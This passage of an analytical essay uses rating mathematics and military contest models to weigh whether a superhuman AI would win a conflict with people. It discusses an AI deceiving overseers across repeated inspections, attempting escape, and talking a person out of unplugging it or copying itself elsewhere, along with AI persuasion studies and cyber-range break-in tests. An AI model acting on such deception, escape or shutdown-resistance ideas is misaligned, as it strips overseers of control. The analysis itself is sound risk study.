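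Inferring one rating gap from others is even riskier in these games than in chess. The Generals.io program won 88% of its games against people rated below 80 on the site's scale, which puts it about 350 points above them. It is about 180 points above Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as the best player ever. Subtracting would put Mithraaaa only 170 points above the lower group, but that figure is unreliable. Sokota and colleagues warn that randomised play can make the gap between two players smaller than their results against a third player would predict.

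### When the total decides

A favourite with a small edge benefits from playing many rounds if the side that wins most of them wins the contest. The table assumes that every round is independent.

| Rounds | 51% chance per round | 55% chance per round | 60% chance per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51% | 55% | 60% |
| 11 | 53% | 63% | 75% |
| 101 | 58% | 84% | 98% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

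In rating terms, someone who wins 60% of rounds has a lead of 70 points, but winning 98% of matches corresponds to nearly 700. *Elo Win Probability Calculator* gives a rule for players who are almost equal. A best-of-three match multiplies the rating gap by 3/2, and a best-of-five by 15/8. For any odd number of rounds n, the multiplier is

n × C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) / 2^(n − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For 101 rounds it is about 8. The multiplier grows roughly with the square root of n, so a match has to be four times as long to double the gap.

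Luck matters much less over a long match than in a single game. In 50%-chess, a player who would be 800 points ahead in ordinary chess wins about 75% of games, but would almost never lose a match of 101 games. If a conflict between people and an AI consisted of thousands of small contests over money, computers and public opinion, luck would protect people very little. The weaker side would have a better chance if everything depended on one uncertain event.

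### Playing until one side is ruined

In other contests, a side drops out when it has nothing left. Suppose the two sides hold T units between them, and the loser of each round hands one unit to the winner. The favourite wins each round with probability p, and r stands for (1 − p)/p. If h(i) is the favourite's chance of ending up with everything when he holds i units, then

h(i) = p × h(i + 1) + (1 − p) × h(i − 1)

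because after the next round he will have either one unit more or one fewer. Rearranging gives

h(i + 1) − h(i) = r × (h(i) − h(i − 1))

Each extra unit therefore adds r times as much to his chance as the unit before it. His chance is 0 with no units and 1 with all T, and adding up the steps between gives

h(i) = (1 − r^i) / (1 − r^T)

If both sides start with N units, this simplifies to 1/(1 + r^N). The odds of winning the whole contest are then the odds of winning one round raised to the power N, so the rating gap is N times as large. A favourite who wins 55% of rounds has a lead of about 35 points in each round. With 20 units on each side, his lead in the whole contest is 697 points, and he wins 98% of the time.

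Unequal reserves can remove much of this advantage. The next table keeps the 55% edge and divides 100 units between the sides.

| Favourite's units | Opponent's units | Favourite's chance of winning everything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99 | 18% |
| 5 | 95 | 63% |
| 10 | 90 | 87% |
| 20 | 80 | 98% |

A favourite with 5 units against 95 is in serious danger early on, because a short run of bad luck can ruin him. If he survives that period, the size of his opponent's reserves hardly matters. Even if those reserves were unlimited, he would start with a 63% chance of never being ruined.

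The size of the stakes can matter more than the size of the reserves. If the side with 95 units can insist on stakes of five units, losing the first round ruins the favourite, and its chance of winning falls from 63% to 19%. A weaker side with more resources should therefore try to force a few large confrontations early, while a stronger side with few resources should keep the stakes small until its resources have grown. By this reasoning, a slow series of minor clashes would be a bad plan for people facing a rogue AI that still had little money or computing power.

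In real conflicts, one side seldom gains exactly what the other loses. In Generals.io, opposing armies destroy each other one for one, and captured land produces new troops. Straka and colleagues note that small early mistakes can therefore decide the game. When gains produce further gains like this, the first few rounds, and luck in those rounds, matter more than the formula implies.

### When one upset is enough

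Some contests end with a single failure. A side that wins each round with probability p has a chance p^n of winning all n of them, and

P(at least one loss) = 1 − p^n

With p at 0.99 and n at 100, the chance of at least one loss is 63%. A 99% win rate corresponds to a gap of nearly 800 points, so even a gap that large is not enough for a side that has to win a hundred times in a row. To have a 95% chance of doing so, its chance of losing each round must be no more than about 1 in 1,950, which takes a gap of about 1,316 points. For ten times as many rounds, it would need roughly 400 more points.

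This arithmetic can work against either side. Suppose an AI is secretly planning to take power and has a 99% chance of deceiving its overseers at each inspection. They would probably catch it within 100 inspections. Similarly, if the overseers have a 99% chance of stopping each escape attempt, the AI would probably get out within 100 attempts.

If people catch an AI trying to escape, they can shut it down or repair the weakness it used, so it may get no second attempt. But overseers who miss a deception at one inspection can still find it at the next. People therefore benefit from inspecting often and from setting the AI back after each failed attempt. If they can't detect failed attempts, the AI can keep trying at little risk.

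### Rounds that are not independent

All these calculations assume that rounds are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances in the next. Hamilton and colleagues make the same assumption in their analysis of Elo, where each result depends only on who is playing. Real contests violate this assumption because a single cause can affect many rounds and because players can learn.

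Suppose a favourite's method works well against half of his opponents. He wins 80% of rounds against them and 40% against the rest, for an average of 60%. In a match of 101 rounds, he almost always beats the opponents his method works against and almost always loses to the others. His overall chance of winning a match is 51%, whereas it would be 98% if he won 60% of rounds against every opponent.

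A shared cause of failure changes the single-upset calculation even more. If a defence fails 1% of the time through separate accidents, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attacks will succeed. If instead there is a 1% chance that the defence has a flaw that lets every attack through, and it never fails otherwise, 100 attacks have the same 1% chance of success as one attack. Someone who knows only the average failure rate can't tell these cases apart.

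Learning can help either side. In 2019 OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play against it for several days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Its 42 losses came against 29 teams, so some teams beat it more than once. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, won ten games in a row against two professionals before one of them, Grzegorz Komincz, beat it in a live rematch. He repeatedly flew a small force to the edge of its base, and it kept pulling its army back to defend. The rematch used a newly trained version with a more restricted view of the map, so his experience may explain only part of the change in results.

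The human wins against KataGo are a stronger example, because people could repeat one trick against a program that never changed. Sokota and colleagues tried to give Niemeijer a similar opportunity. They told him that Ataraxos would not adapt, gave him time to prepare between games and paid him $100 for each win on top of a $1,000 fee. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for the program. Sokota and colleagues accept that the 20 games were far from independent, which weakens their statistical test. However, any learning by Niemeijer should have lowered the program's score.

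The comparison is clearer in Barrage, where Niemeijer first played 50 games against a version of Ataraxos that didn't search ahead, winning 21, drawing 3 and losing 26. He then played 50 against the version with search, which arranged its pieces the same way and had a similar style. He did worse despite the practice, winning 14, drawing 5 and losing 31. The Generals.io program also kept its lead for two months without changing, and Mithraaaa played it 256 times. Playing a fixed opponent many times doesn't always reveal a weakness, at least to a person working without a machine's help.

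Failures outside the game can also limit a win rate. The Generals.io program lost one of its 23 games against an older program, zero v3, because its connection failed. When Obscuro played 117 games against people of varying strength, Zhang and Sandholm excluded 17 for reasons such as disconnections and opponents who quit or lost on purpose. It scored 97% in the remaining 100. Excluding those games is sensible for measuring skill at Fog of War chess, but a real conflict would include the rounds in which something broke. If technical faults alone caused a side to lose one round in 1,000, its expected score could not exceed 99.9%, the equivalent of a 1,200-point lead, however skilled it was.

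### The cleverer side and the better informed side

Secrecy can make war more likely because rivals misjudge each other's strength, but that doesn't determine whom it helps once fighting starts. In the two-gates example, a weak attacker who learns where the guard is succeeds 80% of the time, while a strong attacker who doesn't know succeeds 70% of the time. If the defender learns the strong attacker's plan, that attacker's chance drops to 40%. Information matters more than skill in this example, though other numbers could change that.

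Information can also make up for material. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* (2022) reports that a Stratego player with more hidden pieces can be better off than an opponent with more pieces in total.

Skill and information are hard to separate, because a skilful player finds out more from the same evidence. Sokota and colleagues measured part of this effect in Ataraxos:

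| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating on the project's own scale |
| --- | --- |
| No search | 2095 |
| Search, guessing hidden pieces as if the opponent moved at random | 2148 |
| Search, guessing hidden pieces from experience | 2218 |

Better guesses added about 70 points, more than the 53 that search added with crude guesses. The margins of error for the two search versions overlap slightly, so the exact gain from better guesses is uncertain.

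Straka and colleagues looked for something similar inside their Generals.io program. They divided the map into 64 blocks and found one component of the network that seemed to track the enemy general, the piece a player must capture to win. Between first contact and the first sighting of the general, this component focused on the right block 32% of the time and came within one block of it 79% of the time, compared with 1.6% and 12% for random guessing. The program may narrow down the location partly from not having been attacked yet, since an enemy starting nearby would already have arrived. Straka and colleagues don't claim that the program's play depends on this component.

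A skilful player may also reveal less information. People found Ataraxos's pieces unusually hard to identify from the way they moved. They also felt it was uncannily lucky, because it always seemed to have the right piece in the right place.

However, the rules of these games hide about as much from one side as from the other. None of the matches tested whether a weaker player with much better information could beat a stronger one. Niemeijer knew that his opponent's strategy was fixed, but he couldn't see its pieces or run a copy of it at home.

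People overseeing an AI might have both kinds of advantage. They could copy it, test the copies thousands of times and record everything it wrote, while the AI might be unable to tell a test from a real opportunity. If the AI broke into their computers, it could reverse this by reading their plans. In the gate example, Titotal's claim that secrecy favours the more intelligent side holds only if the attacker can use his intelligence to find out where the guard is.

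## Conflict without a fixed list of moves

A Stratego player cannot see the ranks of the opposing pieces, but he knows every rank they could have and how each one moves. In a real conflict, neither side has a full list of what the other could have or do. An army may meet a weapon it has never heard of, and a government may find that an ally has changed sides. Proponents of the argument from chess think this makes a more intelligent opponent even more dangerous than ratings suggest, because it can find more ways to win that nobody else has thought of. Critics think intelligence counts for less when the rules are partly unknown, because no one can work out a winning plan just by thinking.

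### Rich domains

The proponents' case comes mainly from short articles that Yudkowsky wrote for Arbital, an online reference site. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) calls an agent uncontainable in a domain if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is uncontainable to a novice on the board but containable in the wider world, because the novice knows it won't knock over the board. People can't be as sure that newer systems will stay within their task, because the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and others reported in 2026 that AI agents had acted outside the boundaries of their tests.

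The article *rich domain* calls a domain rich if it has too many strategies, in too irregular a pattern, for us to find all the best ones, and if what we know about how it works doesn't let us easily show that a given event or goal is out of reach. The article ranks examples from narrow to rich: noughts and crosses as a formal game, formal chess, formal Go, noughts and crosses in the real world, the human brain, the Internet and the real world as a whole.

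Real-world noughts and crosses ranks above Go because the players can do more than make moves on the board. Yudkowsky imagines a program that can't force a win on the board, so it uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the Internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. The article *real is rich* lists similar ways to win a real chess game, such as drugging the opponent, switching pieces while he looks away, or sabotaging the cameras so that he seems to have cheated.

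An agent is strongly uncontainable if it can use facts that we don't know. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of someone from the tenth century who suggests ways to cool a house, such as diverting a stream through the living room, but would not think of an air conditioner. Even with an exact blueprint, he wouldn't expect it to work, because he doesn't know how pressure relates to temperature or how electricity can drive a compressor. A superintelligence might similarly beat people with a plan that they would dismiss even after reading it.

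The same article gives arguments on both sides. Human psychology is complicated and poorly understood, and the tricks people have discovered for exploiting it were often surprising. Earlier generations also didn't know some important laws of nature, and the same is probably true of ours. On the other hand, chemists know their rules well enough to be confident that no intelligence could turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. The apparent absence of visiting aliens is weak evidence that faster-than-light travel is impossible for anyone.

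*Real is rich* proposes giving nearly every superintelligence a modest minimum probability, one-third, of being uncontainable. The exception is a machine whose options are no more complicated than reporting which mathematical statements follow from the standard axioms of set theory. An uncontainable AI would not necessarily win, either. Yudkowsky points out that an AI might surprise people by searching where they search badly, even if it were less competent than they are overall.

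The articles also recommend caution because a smarter opponent could exploit the smallest loophole in our reasoning. Assuming the worst is sensible when designing a secure container, but it does not help us estimate how likely the worst is.

### What a wider search can find

A simple model shows when having more options helps the better searcher. Suppose two sides look for the best plan by examining options at random. The weaker side has time to examine 100 options and the stronger side 1,000.

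| Options in the domain | Stronger side finds the better plan | Both find the same best plan | Weaker side finds the better plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 or fewer | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 200 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 1% | 8% |
| Unlimited | 91% | 0% | 9% |

At first the table supports Yudkowsky. The stronger side has no advantage in a small domain and a large one when there are 1,000 options. After that, adding options hardly changes its chances, and the weaker side starts to find plans that the stronger side missed. If the sides examine s and w options in an unlimited domain, the stronger side's chance of finding the better plan is

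s / (s + w)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with each side's strength given by the number of options it examines. A side that examines ten times as many options as its opponent has a 400-point rating advantage, however rich the domain becomes.

How much better the stronger side's plan will be depends on how the options' values are distributed. If the values follow a bell curve, the best of 100 options averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 averages only 3.2. If instead the chance that an option is worth more than x is 1/x, the best of 1,000 is typically ten times as valuable as the best of 100. Weapons research may sometimes be like this, since the atomic bomb was far more powerful than any earlier weapon.

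Random search probably understates the advantage of intelligence, because a skilful planner looks first where good options are likely and builds on what it finds. But the model also leaves out copying, since once one side has used a new plan, the other can often adopt it without searching.

### Headroom

Katja Grace, co-founder of the research project AI Impacts, argued in 2022 that people may already be close to the best possible performance at some important tasks, which would leave little room for improvement, or headroom. Games with a ceiling on performance leave little headroom for a strong enough player, and physics sets similar limits on some practical tasks. If a heat engine can turn at most two thirds of its heat into work, and engineers already achieve 60%, a perfect design would produce only 11% more work from the same fuel.

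Small improvements can still decide a contest. AlphaZero rediscovered chess openings that people had played for hundreds of years, and experts could understand most of its moves. It controlled the centre, captured pieces and protected its king, as people do, but more consistently, and it would almost never lose to a human. An AI might likewise defeat people with familiar methods, without inventing new kinds of technology. So evidence that people are near a physical limit at one task, such as generating power, does not show that they are hard to beat in a conflict.

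Nobody knows how much headroom the real world has overall, because measuring it would require knowing what perfect play looks like, and people know that only for small games. Some proponents think a human in the real world is like a small child who is playing a third game of chess and still forgets the rules. Critics reply that people usually find the most useful ideas first, so later ones add less.

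### Data, experiments and time

The rules of chess are a perfect model of the game, and a computer can apply them without error and without waiting for physical events. AlphaZero could therefore learn from practice games alone. An AI designing a fusion reactor would have to rely on imperfect simulations, then build experiments to find out where the simulations were wrong.

Thinking faster does not shorten these experiments. If a project needs C months of thinking at human speed and W months of waiting for results, an AI that thinks s times as fast needs

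W + C/s

months. Suppose people would spend 18 months thinking and six months waiting. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster still needs six months and about 13 hours, so it finishes only four times as quickly. To do better, it would have to reduce the waiting, for example by choosing more informative experiments or running several at once.

The air conditioner example supports the critics here. People in the twentieth century were the same species as people in the tenth, and were ahead because of centuries of experiments and accumulated industry. Yudkowsky's side can reply that if the same kind of brain got that far, a much better one should get further. It would also start with the published results of those experiments, so only what people haven't yet tested would hold it back.

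Chaos is another limit on planning. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in the starting measurements keep growing. If the errors double every d days, the time before an initial error ε grows to an unacceptable size Δ is

d × log2(Δ/ε)

days. With errors that double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only 20 days. An immense advantage in knowledge would therefore give a planner less than three weeks of extra foresight.

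But an agent doesn't always need to predict far ahead. A driver gets home by correcting the steering as he goes, without predicting what every other car will do. Chaos therefore matters most for a plan that has to work the first time without adjustment, such as a surprise attack, and less for an AI that can watch events and react faster than people do.

### A player who can pull the plug

A man playing a chess engine has almost no chance of winning on the board. But if he can unplug the computer whenever he is losing, and the engine gets no credit for an unfinished game, he can stop it from winning however strong it is. If the engine can send him messages, it might try to keep him from unplugging the computer by offering to teach him, warning him that he will lose his files, or convincing him that he is winning.

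Let w be the engine's chance of winning on the board, d the chance that the man sees in time that he is losing and reaches for the plug, and p the chance that the engine talks him out of it. The engine's chance of winning is then

w × (1 − d × (1 − p))

The table sets w at 99.9%, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 1,200 points if there are no draws.

| Man reaches for the plug in time | Engine talks him out of it | Engine wins |
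| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 50% | 95% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% |

Another thousand rating points would add at most a tenth of a percentage point to any of these results. The engine would gain much more from being persuasive or from hiding that it is winning. Mr. Humman thought his game was undecided until he lost his last rook, so he would have tried to unplug the engine too late.

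Both sides can add more moves. The man could resolve to unplug the computer at nine o'clock whatever the engine tells him. The engine could copy itself to another machine at half past eight, or pay someone to guard the socket. Proponents point out that the man can't list everything the engine might try. But if he acts before the game starts, he can decide whether the computer has a network connection and whether the engine can send messages. *Real is rich* treats restricting the AI's options in this way as a central difficulty in one approach to building a safe question-answering AI. The builders would have to make the domain narrow even for the AI, and know that they had succeeded.

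In this example, the result depends on changing people's minds and getting past the barriers they set up, and chess ratings measure neither ability. Researchers tested AI systems on tasks of both kinds in 2026.

### Persuasion against experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments with a total of 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes. The table gives each group's effect compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

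| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching involved practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their average improved by one point, which could be due to chance.

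When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it no longer did better than the coached debaters. Without those limits, it had written 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in about 95 seconds. The limits also reduced the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

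This is some evidence of limited headroom in short written arguments, since the AI seems to have won by volume. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the researchers imposed the length limit by instructing an existing system. Leela got much better at playing without a knight after its builders trained it for that handicap, and an AI trained to write short messages might improve too. An AI in a real conflict also wouldn't have to write at human speed unless its listeners could insist on it.

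In the fourth experiment, people had a conversation and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

The effects on opinion mostly faded. Among people who answered again after a median of ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. An AI might have to keep talking to people if it needed their lasting support, but it would not have to if it needed only a single signature or password.

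The listeners were paid volunteers who had agreed to the conversation and had little to lose by changing their minds. Nobody argued the other side at the same time. A guard with orders not to release an AI would be harder to persuade, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that an AI may be unable to reach the people it wants to persuade. The experiments therefore make a persuasive engine more plausible, but they don't provide a value for p in the plug example.

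### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether AI systems can break into them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes an April 2026 test on The Last Ones, a range that simulates a company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. In later tests it succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). It also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, after failing to finish that attack in April.

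These networks had no defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

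The models had to obtain the stored form of an administrator's password. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. This suggests that the critics' point about slow experiments is weaker inside computer networks, where a test may take seconds. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

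Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but again it had no security team, and no human or AI responded to the attack. A setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login details. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network was smaller and simpler than most real ones. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the newest models could perhaps break into some British company networks on their own. He added that the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

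The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones.

These tests are closer to puzzles than to conflicts, because the network never changes in response to the attack. A real defender can disconnect a machine, replace passwords or repair a flaw while the attack is under way. Haigh's advice includes fixing weaknesses within hours and taking old systems offline if nobody can monitor them. An AI attacker might still move too fast for such measures to work, but AISI's ranges did not test that.

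### Why there is no common rating

Calculating a rating gap requires players who meet each other, or at least share opponents, and agreement on what counts as a win. The persuasion data show how much the definition of a win matters. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the various human groups. Suppose the AI and a human each try to convert one such person, and the contest is a draw if both succeed or both fail. The AI's expected score is then 57% to 62%, a gap of about 50 to 85 rating points.

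Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a new human persuader would have less than a 0.1% chance of being more persuasive than the AI on average. If a win means having the better long-run average, the rating gap is more than 1,200 points. Neither figure is more correct than the other. A single attempt to persuade one guard is more like the first contest, while a national campaign is more like the second.

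The network tests show that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at this task than GPT-5.6 Sol, but not by how much, even if Zero Energy is treated as an opponent with a fixed rating. Sol never beat Zero Energy, while Astra won all twelve of its attempts. Twelve straight wins are consistent with a success rate as low as 78%, which corresponds to a lead of about 220 points over Zero Energy.

AISI has tried using time as a common scale for cyber tasks. It estimates how long human experts would need for the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026, AISI found that this time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. By May the best models were completing nearly all of its longest tasks, so the scale could no longer measure them well. AISI warned against treating any single benchmark as a precise measure of ability.

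Even within computer security, different skills improve at different rates. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, Irregular's scores rose from 94% to 100% for simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% for finding and exploiting flaws. They rose only from 51% to 52% for evading detection, which would matter most against an active defender.

Combining such scores with results for persuasion, weapons design or military planning would require deciding how much each ability contributes to winning a conflict. In chess, game results settle that question, but no such results exist for conflicts between people and a superhuman AI.

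## What the record of wars says about superiority and victory

Nobody has fought a war against a superhuman machine, but historians have recorded the forces and outcomes of hundreds of wars and battles. Economists connect the two with a contest success function, a formula that gives each side's chance of winning from the effort or forces it commits. In the most common version, a side with forces x that faces an opponent with forces y has a win probability of

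p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

The exponent m sets how strongly superiority affects the outcome. If m is 0, the size of the forces makes no difference and each side wins half the time. If m is very large, the bigger side is almost certain to win.

### Forces as rating points

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with strengths of x^m and y^m. The odds ratio is (x/y)^m, and in the Elo formula it is 10^(D/400). Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

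D = 400 × m × log10(x/y)

so a ratio of forces converts directly into a rating gap.

| Exponent m | Twice the forces | Win probability | Ten times the forces | Win probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 60 points | 59% | 200 points | 76% |
| 1 | 120 points | 67% | 400 points | 91% |
| 2 | 241 points | 80% | 800 points | 99% |
| 4 | 482 points | 94% | 1,600 points | 99.99% |

*Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) treats the exponent m as a measure of noise. Each side's performance in a battle is its military capacity multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. In logarithms, the random factor is added to capacity, just as a chess player's good or bad day is added to their rating. A low m means that luck varies widely compared with differences in strength.

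The formula can also include advantages other than numbers. If a defender's position makes each of its soldiers worth three attackers, and m is 1, the defender has a bonus of 191 points, much as White has one in chess. Stalemates need another constant, c, which is greater than 1:

P(first side wins) = x^m / (x^m + c × y^m)

With c = 2 and m = 1, equal forces each win a third of the time and draw the remaining third. A side with twice its opponent's forces wins 50% of the time, loses 20% and draws 30%.

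### Ratios and differences

The formula depends only on the ratio of the forces, so 100 soldiers against 200 have the same chance as 1,000 against 2,000. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares it with a form that depends on the difference:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

Here k, like m in the ratio form, sets how strongly an advantage in forces affects the chance of winning. This is also the Elo formula, but with the forces themselves as ratings, whereas the ratio form uses their logarithms. Each extra unit therefore adds the same number of points, however many units a side already has. The table uses m = 1 and k = 0.02.

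| Weaker side's forces | Stronger side's forces | Weaker side's chance, ratio form | Weaker side's chance, difference form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 12% |
| 100 | 200 | 33% | 12% |
| 1,100 | 1,200 | 48% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 33% | 1 in 500 million |

Hirshleifer expects the ratio form to apply when the battlefield is uniform, both sides have full information, and weapons never lose their effect. He expects the difference form to apply when the losing side can hide, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted. Under the difference form, a side that commits nothing can still keep part of the prize, because p can stand for a share of the prize as well as the chance of winning all of it.

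In the difference form, reinforcements also help most when the sides are equal, whereas in the ratio form they help most while a side is still the smaller one. Hirshleifer cites the military historian Trevor Dupuy, whose curves for Allied and German forces in the Second World War are steepest close to equality. The curves are slightly off centre, which Dupuy attributed to the greater effectiveness of German units.

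### Lanchester's laws

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described combat without any luck at all. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, gives his equations. If every soldier can fire at any enemy, each side's losses are proportional to the number of enemies:

dx/dt = −κy and dy/dt = −φx

where κ and φ measure how deadly each side's soldiers are. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that φx² − κy² stays the same throughout the battle. If it is positive, the side with x soldiers wins, and the formula gives the number of survivors. This is Lanchester's square law.

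Suppose 1,000 soldiers fight 800 who are equally deadly. The larger army wins with √(1,000² − 800²) = 600 survivors. But if the smaller army's commander can make the larger army fight in two halves, the 800 beat the first 500 with about 624 survivors and the second 500 with about 374, winning the war without better weapons.

Lanchester also proposed a linear law, in which each side's losses are proportional to the product of the two forces' sizes. This suits soldiers who fight one against one or fire blindly into an area. Under this law, a force of 1,000 beats a force of 800 with 200 survivors, and dividing either force makes no difference.

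Hirshleifer notes that Lanchester's equations correspond to a contest success function with an infinite m, since the stronger side always wins. The square in the square law describes how quality trades against numbers, not an m of 2. To match its opponent, an army with half as many soldiers needs each of them to be four times as deadly under the square law, but only twice as deadly under the linear law.

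Tests of the laws have given mixed results. J. H. Engel showed in 1954 that the square law closely matched the daily number of American troops on Iwo Jima, where the Japanese defenders received no reinforcements. Later researchers found that none of the laws fitted the daily losses well in the battles of Kursk and the Ardennes.

### Fitting the formula to battles

Dupuy and his colleagues at the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization (HERO) compiled the main dataset on battles, which begins in 1600. Military historians recorded the forces on each side and judged qualities such as leadership and morale.

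Hwang used battles from seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War to compare contest success functions. He built a family of formulas that shift smoothly from the ratio form to the difference form as one extra parameter changes, so that he could use the data to choose between them. According to Jia and Skaperdas, he concluded that the ratio form fits the seventeenth-century wars. *Technology of military conflict, military spending, and war* (Hwang 2012) later used the same family to study how states divide their resources between arms and productive investment.

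The Second World War records can't show whether the ratio form or the difference form fits better, because they give only the ratio of the two sides' combat power, and a difference can't be calculated from a ratio. The best evidence for the ratio form therefore comes from armies with pikes and muskets. Jia and Skaperdas add that researchers in other fields have struggled to tell such curves apart. According to one survey, reliably distinguishing the logistic curve from the normal curve, both of which are used in chess ratings, would take an unrealistic amount of data.

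In a study that Jia and Skaperdas summarise, Ralph Rotte and Christoph Schmidt used the HERO battles to estimate how much each advantage adds to an attacker's chance of winning.

| Attacker's advantage | Change in the chance of winning, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Better leadership | 45 |
| Better morale | 27 |
| Better intelligence about the enemy | 26 |
| Better logistics | 20 |
| Surprise | 14 |
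| Raising the force ratio by one | 5 |

Rotte and Schmidt found no clear effect from training, technology or posture. Attackers outnumbered defenders by 2.2 to 1 on average. An exponent of roughly one half would produce a five-point gain at that ratio and make tenfold superiority worth only about 200 rating points. This conversion is rough because Rotte and Schmidt did not fit a contest success function.

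Rotte and Schmidt's figure for leadership supports the argument from chess, but the historians who judged the commanders knew who had won and may have credited winners with good leadership because they won. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam, who also used these data, reply that strong hindsight bias would make nearly every judged quality correlate closely with victory, but few do. This reply is less convincing for Rotte and Schmidt's results, in which five of the eight qualities have clear effects.

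Even the counts of soldiers depend partly on the result. Jia and Skaperdas point out that a side that is winning may hold back its reserves, and a side that has lost hope may stop sending troops. They expect this to matter less in large battles than in small ones. Errors in the counts, a separate problem, usually make superiority look less important than it was. Weapons have also changed so much that Rotte and Schmidt divide the period since 1600 into seven eras, and an exponent from one century may not apply to the next.

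### From battles to whole wars

Political scientists usually measure a state's power with an index that combines population, urban population, steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending. The capability ratio compares two states on this index. *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) tested how well the ratio predicts the outcomes of militarised disputes, which range from threats of force to full wars, and found that it did barely better than random guessing.

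Most of these disputes end without a winner, so there are few victories for a measure of relative power to predict. How researchers combine the data also matters. Carroll and Kenkel used machine learning to build a better predictor of outcomes, which suggests that power matters but the capability ratio summarizes it poorly.

In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), Ivan Arreguín-Toft studied only wars in which one side had at least ten times the other's armed forces and population combined. He found that the stronger side won about 71% of those fought between 1800 and 1998, equivalent to a rating gap of about 154 points. If we treat every war as exactly ten to one, m is about 0.4, close to the rough figure from the battles.

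The stronger side's share of victories fell from 88% in the first half of the nineteenth century to 45% in the second half of the twentieth, which lowers the implied rating gap from about 350 points to −35. Arreguín-Toft's explanation is that weak sides do better when they refuse to fight the way their opponent prefers, for example by answering a conventional invasion with guerrilla war.

In *Military Power* (2004), Stephen Biddle argued that force employment, his term for the doctrine and tactics an army uses, largely determines who wins modern wars. Hwang summarises Biddle as arguing that greater numbers can sometimes be almost irrelevant.

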